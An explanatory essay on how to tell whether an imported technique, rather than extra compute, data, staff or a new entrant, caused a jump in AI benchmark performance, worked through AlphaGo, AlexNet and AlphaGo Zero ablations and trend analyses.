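# How to Tell Whether an Imported Technique Caused a Jump in AI Performance

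## What is being asked, and why the possible causes arrive together

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) with fixed measures, such as the share of photographs a program labels correctly or its rating against other players of a game. The best result on most of these measures rises slowly from year to year. Occasionally it jumps, often soon after somebody applies a method that had already worked in a different field. The method tends to get the credit and may deserve it, but more chips, a larger team and a richer sponsor usually arrive in the same months, and any of these could also have raised the score. Attribution means working out how much of the jump each one caused.

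For example, in October 2015 AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none. Earlier Go programs chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many quick games from the positions being considered and favours the moves that win most often. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, kept that search and added deep convolutional neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to judge positions. Such networks had already worked well in image recognition, and DeepMind gave them the board as a 19-by-19 image.

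Besides using the new method, the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 176 graphics processors (GPUs), which are well suited to neural networks. Crazy Stone, the best of the older programs in DeepMind's tournament, ran on 32 CPUs and no GPUs. DeepMind's paper has twenty authors, and Google funded the work.

DeepMind measured the leap in Elo, a rating of playing strength in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts their expected score. A player who is D points ahead should score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, so a lead of 230 points means winning about 79 per cent of the time. Crazy Stone was rated 1,929, while AlphaGo was rated 2,890 on a single machine and 3,140 on the large cluster. The single-machine version's lead of 961 points over Crazy Stone implies an expected score above 99 per cent. That version won 494 of its 495 games against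 other programs.

### The imported technique and its four rivals

A performance jump is a gain on a fixed measure that is much larger than the recent trend would predict. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI, converts the excess into years of progress at the old rate. For example, if a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, it would have taken a hundred years to reach 800. A new device that reaches 800 today is therefore a jump of 95 years. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), 20 of 38 technological trends contain at least one jump of ten years or more. The group had looked for trends with jumps, so that proportion is roughly an upper bound. The number of years measures how surprising a result is but doesn't identify its cause.

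An imported technique is a method that worked in one field before anyone applied it to the field where the jump occurred. To credit it with the jump, a researcher needs a baseline (the older system or method used for comparison) and must address four rival explanations.

The most obvious rival explanation is compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) checked a prediction that the best median score across a set of Atari video games would be between 300 and 500 per cent of a professional tester's level at the end of 2017. A system called Ape-X met the prediction with 434 per cent. But Ape-X used far more computing power and game experience than its predecessors, and the best result Brundage knew of with the earlier amounts of both was 223 per cent. Marc Bellemare,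 an Atari specialist whom Brundage consulted, thought the comparison was "more measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers" than progress in technique.

Effort is the number, skill and working time of the people on the problem, and the money behind them. In an earlier analysis from February 2016, Brundage estimated that the AlphaGo team had 15 to 20 people, compared with one or two on a competing program at Facebook. Brundage argued that a large group of experts should make progress on almost anything. On this view, the case for the method would have been much stronger if DeepMind had applied its existing Atari-playing algorithm to Go and got the same result.

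Data, the examples a system learns from, can improve at the same time as everything else. AlphaGo's move-suggesting network learned from 29.4 million positions in games between strong human players.

The last rival explanation is a new entrant, an organisation that had not worked on the problem before. It may bring engineering habits and a tolerance for expensive experiments that the field lacked. It can be hard to decide who counts as new. DeepMind was new to Go as an organisation, but some of its people were not. David Silver had co-written work on computer Go as early as 2007.

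Each of the four is a potential confounder, a factor that arrives with the suspected cause and could produce the same effect.

### Why they coincide

Confounders don't turn up at random, so an observer can't count on eventually finding a case in which the method came alone. Some methods are close to useless without extra compute. Silver and colleagues note that evaluating their networks took several orders of magnitude more computation than the rules of thumb in traditional search, so a Go team that adopted the method also had to find the hardware. Adding hardware then made the program stronger. Full AlphaGo was rated 2,181 with one GPU and 2,890 with eight. Gains like that give a team good reason to buy more GPUs, which it would not have if its program couldn't use them.

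Language models show the same problem over a longer period. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. It measures the Transformer's advantage as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow for the old method to match the new one. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach an easy target and 29 times to reach a harder one. The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent method, meaning that its advantage over its predecessor changes with the amount of compute. Compute budgets for notable models have meanwhile grown about fourfold a year, so the Transformer's measured advantage would have risen every year even if its design had not changed. An observer who knew only the dates and scores would have mistaken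 that rise for a stream of new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill (2025) that correcting for such biases, notably the correlation between compute and measured efficiency, could cut one well-known estimate of algorithmic progress by a factor of about ten.

Growing compute budgets may also have led researchers to develop methods suited to large scale, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A laboratory with few chips has little incentive to look for a design that works well only at large scale, and it couldn't confirm the design's worth if it found one. If they are right, the spending is part of the reason the method exists.

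Data is similarly hard to separate from the method. When DeepMind trained its position-judging network on human games, the network memorised the outcomes, and its error was 0.19 on games it had seen but 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then trained it on 30 million new positions, each from a separate game that AlphaGo's own move-suggesting network had played against itself. With this data, the two errors were 0.226 and 0.234. The method had produced the data it needed to be usable, and the whole process used compute.

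The last possible cause is a new organisation entering the field. A wealthy laboratory usually enters a field where something it already knows how to do looks promising. DeepMind, for example, had used convolutional networks on Atari games before it used them on Go. In such cases the organisation brings the technique at the same time as its money, staff and chips.

### Two questions under one name

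"Did the method cause the jump?" can mean "How much does the method contribute to the system as built?" or "Would the jump have happened by that date without the method?" People confuse these two questions, but evidence that helps answer one is often poor evidence for the other.

Engineers can investigate how much a technique contributed with an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system and measures how much performance changes. Explaining when the jump happened requires a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one specified thing had been different. Nobody can rerun history to test that claim, and the answer depends heavily on which thing we imagine changing.

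In Go, these questions have different answers. DeepMind's networks contributed a great deal to AlphaGo, whose rating fell from 2,890 to 1,457 when both were removed. But Brundage points out that rivals were already adding neural networks. Facebook's program had climbed two or three amateur ranks in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen, another leading program, briefly reached a high amateur rank in January 2016, reportedly because it had added them too. If DeepMind alone had left the networks out, somebody else would probably have raised the record with them, perhaps later and by less. If nobody had used them, Go programs would have had to keep improving by search alone. An ablation of AlphaGo doesn't show what would have happened in either case.

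The imported technique also predates the jump. In 2008, Sutskever and Nair published work on convolutional networks that imitated expert Go players. Before AlphaGo, the best network trained only by imitation won 11 per cent of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program. DeepMind's network, trained by imitation and then by self-play, won 85 per cent. Neither network used search. The availability of convolutional networks therefore cannot by itself explain why the jump came in 2015.

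The discrepancy can also go the other way. Suppose a method has a modest early success, and a sponsor pays for a huge cluster because of it. An ablation that removes the method from the final system but keeps the cluster would show that the method adds little, even though the cluster would not exist without the method.

### When causes work together

Even a method's contribution to a finished system may have no single value. The table below gives an invented example. A field's best system scores 40, and a new system with a new method and more compute scores 80. Someone has also built the two systems in between, one with only the new method and the other with only more compute.

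| Invented scores | Old compute | New compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 40 | 45 |
| New method | 50 | 80 |

The method alone adds 10 points and the compute alone adds 5, but together they add 40. The other 25 points appear only when both are present, so they can't be credited to either one alone. This is an interaction, which occurs when two causes together produce more or less than the sum of their separate effects.

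Two careful experimenters could now publish very different findings. One adds the method to the old system, gains 10 points and credits the method with a quarter of the jump. The other removes it from the new system, sees the score fall from 80 to 45 and credits it with seven-eighths. Removing the new compute instead lowers the score by 30 points, so the two ablations together account for 65 points of a 40-point gain. Both measurements are correct, because the method adds more points with the new compute than without it. The 25 points counted twice can be divided by convention, but the choice of convention isn't a finding about the system. One such convention is the Shapley value, which averages each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added.

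In real systems, changes made together can add more or less than the sum of their separate gains. GPUs did not help the version of AlphaGo without networks, which made no use of them, but the full program gained 709 Elo points between one GPU and eight, a pattern that resembles the invented table. The gains from the two networks overlapped. Starting from 1,457, the position-judging network alone added 620 points and the move-suggesting network alone added 959, but together they added 1,433, 146 less than the sum. Gundlach and colleagues found a bigger shortfall in language models. Multiplying the separate gains from a set of design changes predicted a 21.7-fold saving in compute, but the changes together delivered a 7.9-fold saving.

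The choice of scale matters here too. Suppose one change cuts compute by a factor of 2, another by a factor of 10, and the two together by a factor of 20. There is no interaction if the gains are multiplied, but a large one if they are added. The invented table shows an interaction on either scale, since multiplying the separate improvements predicts a score of about 56.

### Why forecasters need the cause

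Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* described AlphaGo's rise under the heading "Coming out of nowhere". Brundage thought this sort of surprise was partly avoidable, because the trend in computer Go came from small teams with modest hardware, and people could have expected better results once a large team with a lot of hardware took up the problem. Budgets, chip orders and hiring often become visible before results do, so observers get some warning of a jump that comes from spending, but researchers dispute how regularly jumps follow investment.

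A transferable method gives less warning of a jump. It may already be published in another field, and it can cause a second jump in any lagging field that suits it, without unusual spending beforehand. Monte Carlo tree search, the previous breakthrough in Go, spread to other fields before Go programs adopted a method from elsewhere. Silver and colleagues credit it with corresponding advances in planning, scheduling and other domains.

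Forecasts about AI itself now rely on this reasoning. Patel (2026) used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away but, after watching AI's recent progress in fields where a computer can verify the answer, now expects it to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). How much weight this forecast deserves depends on what caused the jump in mathematics. If the cause was training methods that work wherever answers are easy to verify, those methods should also work for much of AI research. If most of the gain came from concentrating money and specialists on mathematics, where they go next is a better guide to the next jump.

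## Listing everything that changed: the ImageNet result of 2012

The first step in attributing a jump in performance is to list what differed between the old result and the new one. The researcher chooses one measure and two systems to compare, traces the method to its source field with dates, and then tabulates the changes in compute, data, people, organisations and test rules. This requires no new experiments and can rule out some explanations immediately.

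AlexNet is a convolutional neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered in the 2012 ImageNet contest. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 its organisers held a yearly contest to recognise the objects in them. AlexNet suits this exercise because the contest is well documented.

### Fixing the measure and the two systems

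The contest scored programs by top-5 error. A program could name up to five of 1,000 categories for each photograph, and it made an error if none of them matched the label. According to ImageNet's 2011 rules, programs were allowed several guesses so that they would not lose credit for naming an object that was in the photograph but not in the label.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, report three scores for AlexNet on this measure. One network had an error of 18.2 per cent, and the average of five had 16.4 per cent. Adding two networks that had first trained on 15 million ImageNet photographs lowered the error to 15.3 per cent. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, scored 26.2 per cent.

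The fairest comparison is between the 16.4% error from averaging the first five networks and Tokyo's 26.2%, a lead of 9.8 points. The ImageNet organisers' results page shows that Tokyo had also combined several classifiers, using only the contest's own images. The often-quoted lead of 10.9 points, from 15.3% against 26.2%, includes 1.1 points from the two additional networks and their extra data. Both leads include 1.8 points gained by averaging the first five networks.

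The 2011 winner, from Xerox Research Centre Europe, is a worse baseline than Tokyo's entry, even though its error of 25.8 per cent was slightly lower, because the organisers changed the test in between. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, report that dog breeds replaced 90 categories in 2012. The Xerox team entered again that year with partners and a training method that did about 2 per cent better on practice images, yet its error rose to 27.1 per cent, so the new test was probably harder. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) omits 2011 from its table of winners, so a reader sees a drop from 28.2 to 16.4 per cent and could easily credit AlexNet with all of it.

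Krizhevsky and colleagues also ran a single network on the 2010 test, where its top-5 error rate was 17.0 per cent, against 25.7 for the best published rival, so the lead doesn't depend on the dog breeds in the 2012 test. It isn't luck either, because the 99.9 per cent confidence intervals given by Russakovsky and colleagues, 16.0 to 16.8 for AlexNet and 25.7 to 26.7 for Tokyo, are far apart.

### How large the jump was

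AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* compares the result with the trend before it. The best error rate fell 2.4 points in a year, from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 25.8 per cent in 2011. AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points the next year, which would have taken 3.9 years at the earlier rate. AlexNet was therefore about 3 years ahead of the trend.

A straight line may be the wrong way to measure progress, since cutting the error from 50 per cent to 49 should be easier than cutting it from 2 per cent to 1. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error, which counts equal proportional cuts as equal progress, and with its reciprocal, which gives still more weight to cuts at low error. The jump is 4 years on the logarithmic scale and 6 on the reciprocal one. Both figures, like the straight-line one, are below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

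These estimates are also fragile, because the earlier trend is a single step. If the 2011 winner had improved by 1 point instead of 2.4, AlexNet's score would count as a jump of almost ten years on the simplest scale. The unchanged 2010 test offers a partial check. The best error on it fell from 28.2 to 25.7 and then to 17.0 per cent, which is a jump of about two and a half years if the steps were a year apart.

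Tokyo also made a ten-point gain. Its error fell from 44.6 per cent in 2010 to 36.0 in 2011 and 26.2 in 2012, and the last drop is as large as AlexNet's lead. But Tokyo was catching up to the level of 26 or 27 per cent that Oxford and the Xerox partnership had also reached by 2012, while AlexNet's gain started from that level. Oxford VGG, the university's vision group, commented in its slides that classification was "already doing well for its class of methods".

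### Where the method came from

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so it can use the same few numbers to detect a pattern wherever it appears. It learns the filters from labelled examples. Yann LeCun had such a network reading handwritten digits in 1989, and banks began using his technology to process cheques in the mid-1990s.

According to Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, mainstream computer vision researchers spent two decades designing by hand the features that a program extracted from an image, and only the final classifier learned from data. AlexNet's closest rivals in 2012 all took this approach. They used Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of an image's small patches in one long list of numbers.

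Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* finds few architectural differences between AlexNet and LeCun's design, apart from size. A network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million.

Training on GPUs wasn't new either. In 2009, Hinton's group had trained a speech-recognition network using CUDA, Nvidia's 2006 platform for running general calculations on graphics chips. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, February 2011) described convolutional networks trained on GPUs. The conference version, *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, reported the best published error rates on three standard tests: 0.35 per cent on handwritten digits, 2.53 per cent on the toy objects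 of NORB and 19.51 per cent on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) then reported a digit error below 0.3 per cent, which Krizhevsky and colleagues describe as close to human performance.

Researchers had thus begun importing the technique into object recognition more than a year before AlexNet, but nobody had yet entered a network of this kind in a contest with more than a million photographs.

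### What changed depends on the baseline

The next table sets AlexNet beside the best system of the old type and beside its nearest technical relative.

| | Tokyo, 2012 | Cireşan and colleagues, 2011 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Hand-designed features, linear classifiers | Convolutional networks | Convolutional networks with several additions |
| Compute | Not stated in the contest results | GPUs | Two GPUs, five to six days per network |
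| Training data | 1.28 million contest photographs | Tens of thousands of images | The same 1.28 million photographs |
| People named | Seven | Five | Three |
| Organisation | In the contest since 2010 | Not in the contest | First entry |
| Test | ImageNet 2012 | Digits, NORB, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet 2012 |

AlexNet used a different method from Tokyo's entry and had no advantage in data, so a vision researcher who asks why it beat Fisher vectors will look to the network. A neural-network researcher who asks why convolutional networks suddenly worked so well on photographs will look to ImageNet, because AlexNet's method was much the same as that of Cireşan and colleagues but it had far more data. Both researchers are right about the comparison they are making. Krizhevsky and colleagues favoured the data in an epilogue they added for a 2017 reprint, calling the dataset "the essential missing ingredient".

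ImageNet's size was new. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), it had over 3 million labelled images in 2009, while PASCAL VOC, a popular dataset at the time, had 30,000.

The table's first row also leaves out techniques that AlexNet used and LeCun's early networks lacked. Krizhevsky and colleagues ran ablations on some of them. Damping a unit's activity when its neighbours were active cut the top-5 error by 1.2 points, and letting neighbouring units summarise overlapping patches of the image cut it by 0.3. A network spread over two GPUs had an error 1.2 points lower than one with half as many filters per layer on a single GPU. Averaging the predictions for ten crops of each test image cut the error by 1.3 points. These gains add up to 4.0 points, less than half of AlexNet's 8.7-point lead on the 2010 test, though the sum is only a rough guide because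 the gains may interact.

There is no figure in points for the three additions that probably mattered most. The first is dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in a layer at each training step so that they rely less on one another. Without it, the network overfitted badly, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training images that did not carry over to new ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained on random crops and mirror images, and say they would otherwise have had to use much smaller networks. The third addition was a simpler formula for each unit's output, which let a small test network reach a set training error six times faster. Without it, the team could not have experimented with networks as large as AlexNet.

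None of these tests replaced the convolutional design itself, so they leave the contribution of the imported technique unmeasured.

### The argument from timing

Some writers try to identify the decisive factor from dates alone. Alexander Wissner-Gross's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, an essay on the website Edge, counts how many years before each of six celebrated results the key algorithm was proposed and the key dataset became available.

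| Result | Key algorithm | Age in years | Key dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts | 3 |
| Deep Blue at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | Google web and news text | 0 |
| IBM's Watson at *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | Wikipedia and similar documents | 1 |
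| GoogLeNet on ImageNet, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind on Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment | 2 |
| Average | | about 18 | | under 3 |

Wissner-Gross suggests that datasets may have been the limiting factor, and that cultivating them could speed up breakthroughs by an order of magnitude. AlexNet isn't in the table, but it fits the pattern because it combined a 23-year-old algorithm with a 3-year-old dataset.

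But a result that needs several ingredients can't arrive before the last of them, and it often arrives soon after, so the last ingredient often has a short lag however much it contributes. Suppose somebody had collected ImageNet in 1989 and LeCun had invented convolutional networks in 2009. The 2012 system could have been identical, with every part contributing just as much to its score, but the lags would have been swapped and the same argument would have credited the algorithm instead of the dataset.

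Even which ingredient came last depends on how finely one divides them. Hinton and colleagues published dropout in 2012, so on timing alone it is a better explanation of AlexNet's success than ImageNet is. ImageNet itself relied on another recent ingredient. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, and the graduate student Jia Deng had calculated that labelling the images with student help would take more than 18 years. They did it in two with Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks that was only a few years old, so the same reasoning could lead one to credit Amazon.

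Wissner-Gross's way of dating widens the gap between the ages of the algorithms and the datasets. He dates an algorithm from its first proposal, even when the winning system used a much later variant, as GoogLeNet did, but he counts Watson's documents as one year old because they were updated the year before. In the ImageNet and Atari rows, the dataset also supplied the test. Nobody could break a record on ImageNet before ImageNet existed, so the lag between dataset and record could never have been long, whereas the algorithm could be any age.

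The table also contains only successes. Contestants had ImageNet's photographs in both 2010 and 2011, but the winning error fell by only 2.4 points between those years, so the dataset alone was not enough to produce the 2012 jump.

As with AlphaGo, the timing supports a more modest inference, that the older ingredients weren't enough on their own either. According to Understanding AI, attempts in the 1990s to apply neural networks to larger and more complex images went badly, which helps explain why the jump came in 2012 and not in 1995. Wissner-Gross's practical advice may also be sound. If good methods are going unused because there isn't enough data, a new dataset is an excellent investment, however much of the final score one credits to it.

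### Which explanations remain

Better data doesn't explain why AlexNet beat its rivals in 2012, at least for the 16.4 per cent entry. Neither does a change in the test, since all the teams took the same one. A larger team doesn't explain it either, because AlexNet had three people in Toronto while the rival team in Tokyo had seven. In this respect the case is much clearer than AlphaGo's.

The team's skill is harder to dismiss. Toronto was new to the contest, but Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades and Krizhevsky had been training convolutional ones on CIFAR-10 since at least 2010. The 2013 contest provides some evidence about how much their skill mattered. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries that year used deep convolutional networks. Oxford's error dropped from 27.0 to 15.2 per cent and Amsterdam's from 29.6 to 14.3, so other groups could soon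 match AlexNet's score. But the Toronto team had released its GPU code, which gave other groups some of its engineering skill along with the method.

Compute also remains a possible explanation. According to Understanding AI, the two GPUs were hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor. Even if they were only a hundred times faster, AlexNet's five or six days of training would have taken about a year and a half on an ordinary processor. The older methods might have caught up with as much computation, since they also improved with scale. The Xerox partnership's error fell from 33.4 per cent with 64,000 numbers per image to 27.1 per cent with about a million, although the partnership also changed how it combined its classifiers. But Oxford reached 27.3 per cent with only 270,000 numbers, which suggests that the returns were already shrinking. Because the two teams used different systems,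 this comparison makes a compute-only explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

That leaves the convolutional design, the GPUs, the newer training techniques and the team's skill in combining them, along with a dataset that the losing teams also had. Listing these factors doesn't show how much each contributed to the 9.8-point gap, part of which may come from interactions between them. To estimate the contributions, researchers have to build the missing combinations, as Andrej Karpathy later did when he re-ran LeCun's 1989 network with modern techniques, or analyze many systems statistically, as others have done for later progress on ImageNet.

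## Removing the method from the finished system

The AlexNet team never tested its network without the convolutional layers. DeepMind did test AlphaGo without its neural networks, and in 2017 it ran a cleaner test of a single imported technique on AlphaGo's successor.

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, brought the word "ablation" into the field in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Biologists used it for removing part of an organism, such as a piece of brain tissue, to find out what the part does. *The Hearsay Speech Understanding System* (Reddy, Erman and colleagues, 1973) describes a speech program that combined several kinds of knowledge about speech. Engineers had built each part of such programs but did not know how much it added to the final score. Newell's approach was to remove parts and measure the difference, which works only if the program still runs without them.

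### How to run an ablation

The experimenter first chooses which part to remove, and that part should match the claim being tested. AlphaGo used three main parts to judge moves: a policy network that suggested moves, a value network that judged positions, and rollouts, an older method that judged positions by playing quick simulated games to the end. To find out what neural networks did for AlphaGo, the experimenter has to remove both networks, because removing only the policy network tests a narrower claim.

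Replacing the removed method with the best older alternative shows how much the new method improves on it. This is the comparison needed to attribute a jump in performance to the method, because the older systems also had something in that place. Removing the method without a replacement shows only whether the system needs something there, and it is often impossible. AlphaGo's search needs some estimate of which moves are promising, so DeepMind replaced the policy network with a simpler formula that scores moves by small local patterns of stones.

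The rest of the system then needs retuning, since its developers chose the settings to suit the full version. Otherwise the experimenter may attribute a loss to the missing part when bad settings caused it. DeepMind did some of this by giving the removed network's GPUs to the remaining one, two when it removed the policy network and six when it removed the value network. But Silver and colleagues list only one set of search constants, for the match against Fan Hui, and no separate ones for the weakened versions.

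If the ablation involves training, the experimenter should repeat it with several random seeds, the numbers that fix a network's starting state and the order in which it sees its examples. Otherwise identical systems trained with different seeds end up with different scores. If these scores typically vary by a point, a half-point drop in a single run means very little. Playing more test games doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs. Full AlphaGo won 95 per cent of its games against the version without a value network, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 93 to 96. That interval reflects luck in the games but not luck in training, because both versions used the same trained policy network.

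The experimenter also has to hold compute constant, or a slower component can be mistaken for an improvement. DeepMind replaced AlphaGo's policy network with a larger one that averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board. When the networks picked moves directly, without search, the larger one won 69 per cent of games against the original. Inside AlphaGo's search, it won only 5 per cent. Each evaluation took about 55 milliseconds instead of 5, so the search could make far fewer of them in the same time.

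### Removing a part or adding it

One can also run the test in the other direction, by adding the new part to the old system. In the invented table from the first section, the two tests give different answers:

- Gain from adding the method: 50 − 40 = 10
- Loss from removing it: 80 − 45 = 35
- Difference: (80 − 45) − (50 − 40) = 25

The difference between the two figures equals the interaction between the method and the compute, so the two tests agree only when there is no interaction. Removing the method gives the larger figure when the method and the compute reinforce each other, as they do here, and adding it gives the larger figure when their effects overlap.

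The contributions of AlphaGo's policy and value networks overlapped, so removing either network from the full program changed its rating less than adding that network to a version with neither. Removing the policy network lowered the rating by 813 Elo points, while adding it raised the rating by 959, a difference of 146. The difference for the value network is also 146, because both differences are calculated from the same four ratings.

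Adding the method to an old program is the better test for that program's owner, who wants to know what the method would contribute. The owner of the new program wants to know what it would lose without the method, which requires a removal test. Published results mostly come from removal tests, because developers have their own code and not their rivals'. DeepMind, for example, could not put its networks into Crazy Stone. The closest thing to an addition test in Go was the experimental version of Zen that reportedly used neural networks, though its developers may have changed other things as well.

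### AlphaGo with parts missing

DeepMind ran a tournament between seven versions of AlphaGo, all on the same kind of machine with five seconds per move.

| Version | Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 | |
| No value network | Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 | 474 |
| No rollouts | Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 | 713 |
| No policy network | No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 | 813 |
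| Value network only | No | Yes | No | 1,655 | 1,235 |
| Policy network only, without search | Yes | No | No | 1,517 | 1,373 |
| Rollouts only | No | No | Yes | 1,457 | 1,433 |

The policy network contributes the most by this measure, but the amount depends on which other components are present. It adds 959 points to rollouts alone, 813 to rollouts and the value network together, and 522 to the value network alone.

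Removing the rollouts from AlphaGo weakens it more than removing the value network, even though rollouts were the old technique. The Go programs Crazy Stone and Zen also used rollouts, so rollouts can't explain why AlphaGo was so much stronger than they were. An ablation measures how much a system depends on a part, whether the part is new or decades old. To attribute a jump in performance, a researcher also needs a list of what changed.

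DeepMind also tested versions of AlphaGo in which the value network replaced rollouts instead of joining them. This swap raised the rating by 198 points, from 1,457 to 1,655, when the policy network was absent, but lowered it by 239 points when the policy network was present. A researcher could therefore find that the value network judged positions better or worse than rollouts, depending on which version of AlphaGo they tested.

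Even the 239-point gap is less certain than it looks. With a gap that size, the version with rollouts should win about 80 per cent of its games against the version with the value network. It won 61 per cent (confidence interval 52 to 69), which corresponds to a gap of about 80 points. The two figures can differ because an Elo rating summarises results against many opponents in one number, and programs with different strengths and weaknesses don't always fit on a single scale. The larger effects in the table don't have this problem, since full AlphaGo won at least 95 per cent of its games against every weakened version.

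### AlphaGo with less hardware

Hardware can be ablated too. DeepMind kept the method the same and varied the number of processors, this time allowing two seconds per move.

| GPUs | CPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

A second GPU added 557 points, the next two added 112 and the next four added only 40. Going from eight GPUs to the 176 that AlphaGo used against Fan Hui, with 25 times as many CPUs, added 250 points, about a fifth of the 1,211-point gap between the match version and Crazy Stone. Even with two GPUs, AlphaGo was about 800 points ahead of Crazy Stone, although the difference in thinking time makes this comparison approximate. The large cluster is therefore a poor explanation of the jump.

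Large cuts in hardware did weaken the system substantially, however. Running the search on one thread instead of 40 lowered performance by 687 points, about as much as cutting the GPUs from eight to one or removing the rollouts.

This experiment covers only the hardware that AlphaGo used while playing. Training the networks took roughly 1,450 GPU-days, with 50 GPUs running for about three weeks on human games, a day on self-play and a week on the value network. DeepMind tested policy networks from intermediate stages of training and found that small improvements in their accuracy made AlphaGo much stronger. Removing the networks also removes the contribution of this training compute and of the human games, so the 1,433 points that AlphaGo loses without them reflect the combined effect of the method, its data and its training compute.

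### Isolating one import in AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's 2017 system AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself. After three days of training, it beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, by 100 games to none. It ran on 4 of Google's specialised AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee ran on 48. But DeepMind had changed many things at once. AlphaGo Zero used no human games or rollouts, took only the stones and recent moves as input, and used its own search to produce better training examples. It also used a single residual network to choose moves and evaluate positions, instead of two separate networks.

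Residual networks came from image recognition, where researchers at Microsoft introduced them in 2015. In a plain convolutional network, each layer passes its output to the next. A residual network has shortcuts that add the input of each block of layers to the block's output, so the block only has to learn a correction. This makes very deep networks much easier to train.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* separated the effect of the imported residual design from that of one other change, joining two networks into one, by testing all four combinations. Every combination trained on the same set of AlphaGo Zero self-play games with the same objective, then played using AlphaGo Zero's search with five seconds per move. Switching to a residual network raised the rating by over 600 points, and joining the two networks raised it by around another 600. A 600-point lead implies an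 expected score of about 97 per cent, so the import was very valuable by itself. However, the figures are rounded and could hide a modest interaction between the two changes.

This design is much better than comparing AlphaGo Zero with AlphaGo Lee, because the team, the data and the search stay the same. But the residual network was also far deeper than the plain one, so the 600 points measure the combined effect of the shortcuts and the extra depth. Combining them may be fair, since the shortcuts are meant to make depth usable, but also testing a plain network of equal depth would have been useful.

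The experiment may understate what residual networks contributed to AlphaGo Zero because the plain networks learned from games that a stronger, residual network had played. If the plain networks had learned from their own games, they would probably have had worse examples, and the gap might have grown with each round of self-play. Using the same data for every network isolates the network design, but it also removes any benefit the design brings by improving the data.

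An ablation's result also depends on the measure used. Joining the networks slightly reduced their accuracy at predicting professional players' moves but made the program much stronger. In an ablation that measured only prediction, the change would have looked slightly harmful. Silver and colleagues attribute part of the gain in strength to speed, since one network replaces two, but more of it to the joint network learning features useful for both tasks.

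Some evidence for residual networks also comes from outside DeepMind. Cazenave, a computer scientist at Université Paris-Dauphine, reported in *Residual Networks for Computer Go* that they trained faster than the usual convolutional networks and reached the level of a 4 dan player. The benefit is therefore less likely to have depended on something peculiar to DeepMind's code.

The evidence is more indirect for the most famous change, learning without human games. A chart from DeepMind (2017) shows ratings rising from about 3,100 for the version that beat Fan Hui to over 5,000 for AlphaGo Zero. Several things changed between successive versions, so comparing them is not an ablation, but one comparison comes close. AlphaGo Master used AlphaGo Zero's algorithm and network design together with human games and hand-designed inputs. It reached 4,858, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and 5,185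 for the final AlphaGo Zero. So a program that still used human data achieved 1,119 of the 1,446 points gained after AlphaGo Lee. The remaining 327 may not all come from dropping human data, because the final AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days with a network twice as deep as the three-day version's.

### When removal gives the wrong answer

Without its networks, AlphaGo was weaker than the programs it replaced. The version that used only rollouts was rated 472 points below Crazy Stone and won 5 per cent of its games against it. Removing the networks therefore lowered AlphaGo's rating by 1,433 points, while the full system led Crazy Stone by only 961. Treating the 1,433 points as the networks' share of the jump would credit them with about one and a half times the jump itself.

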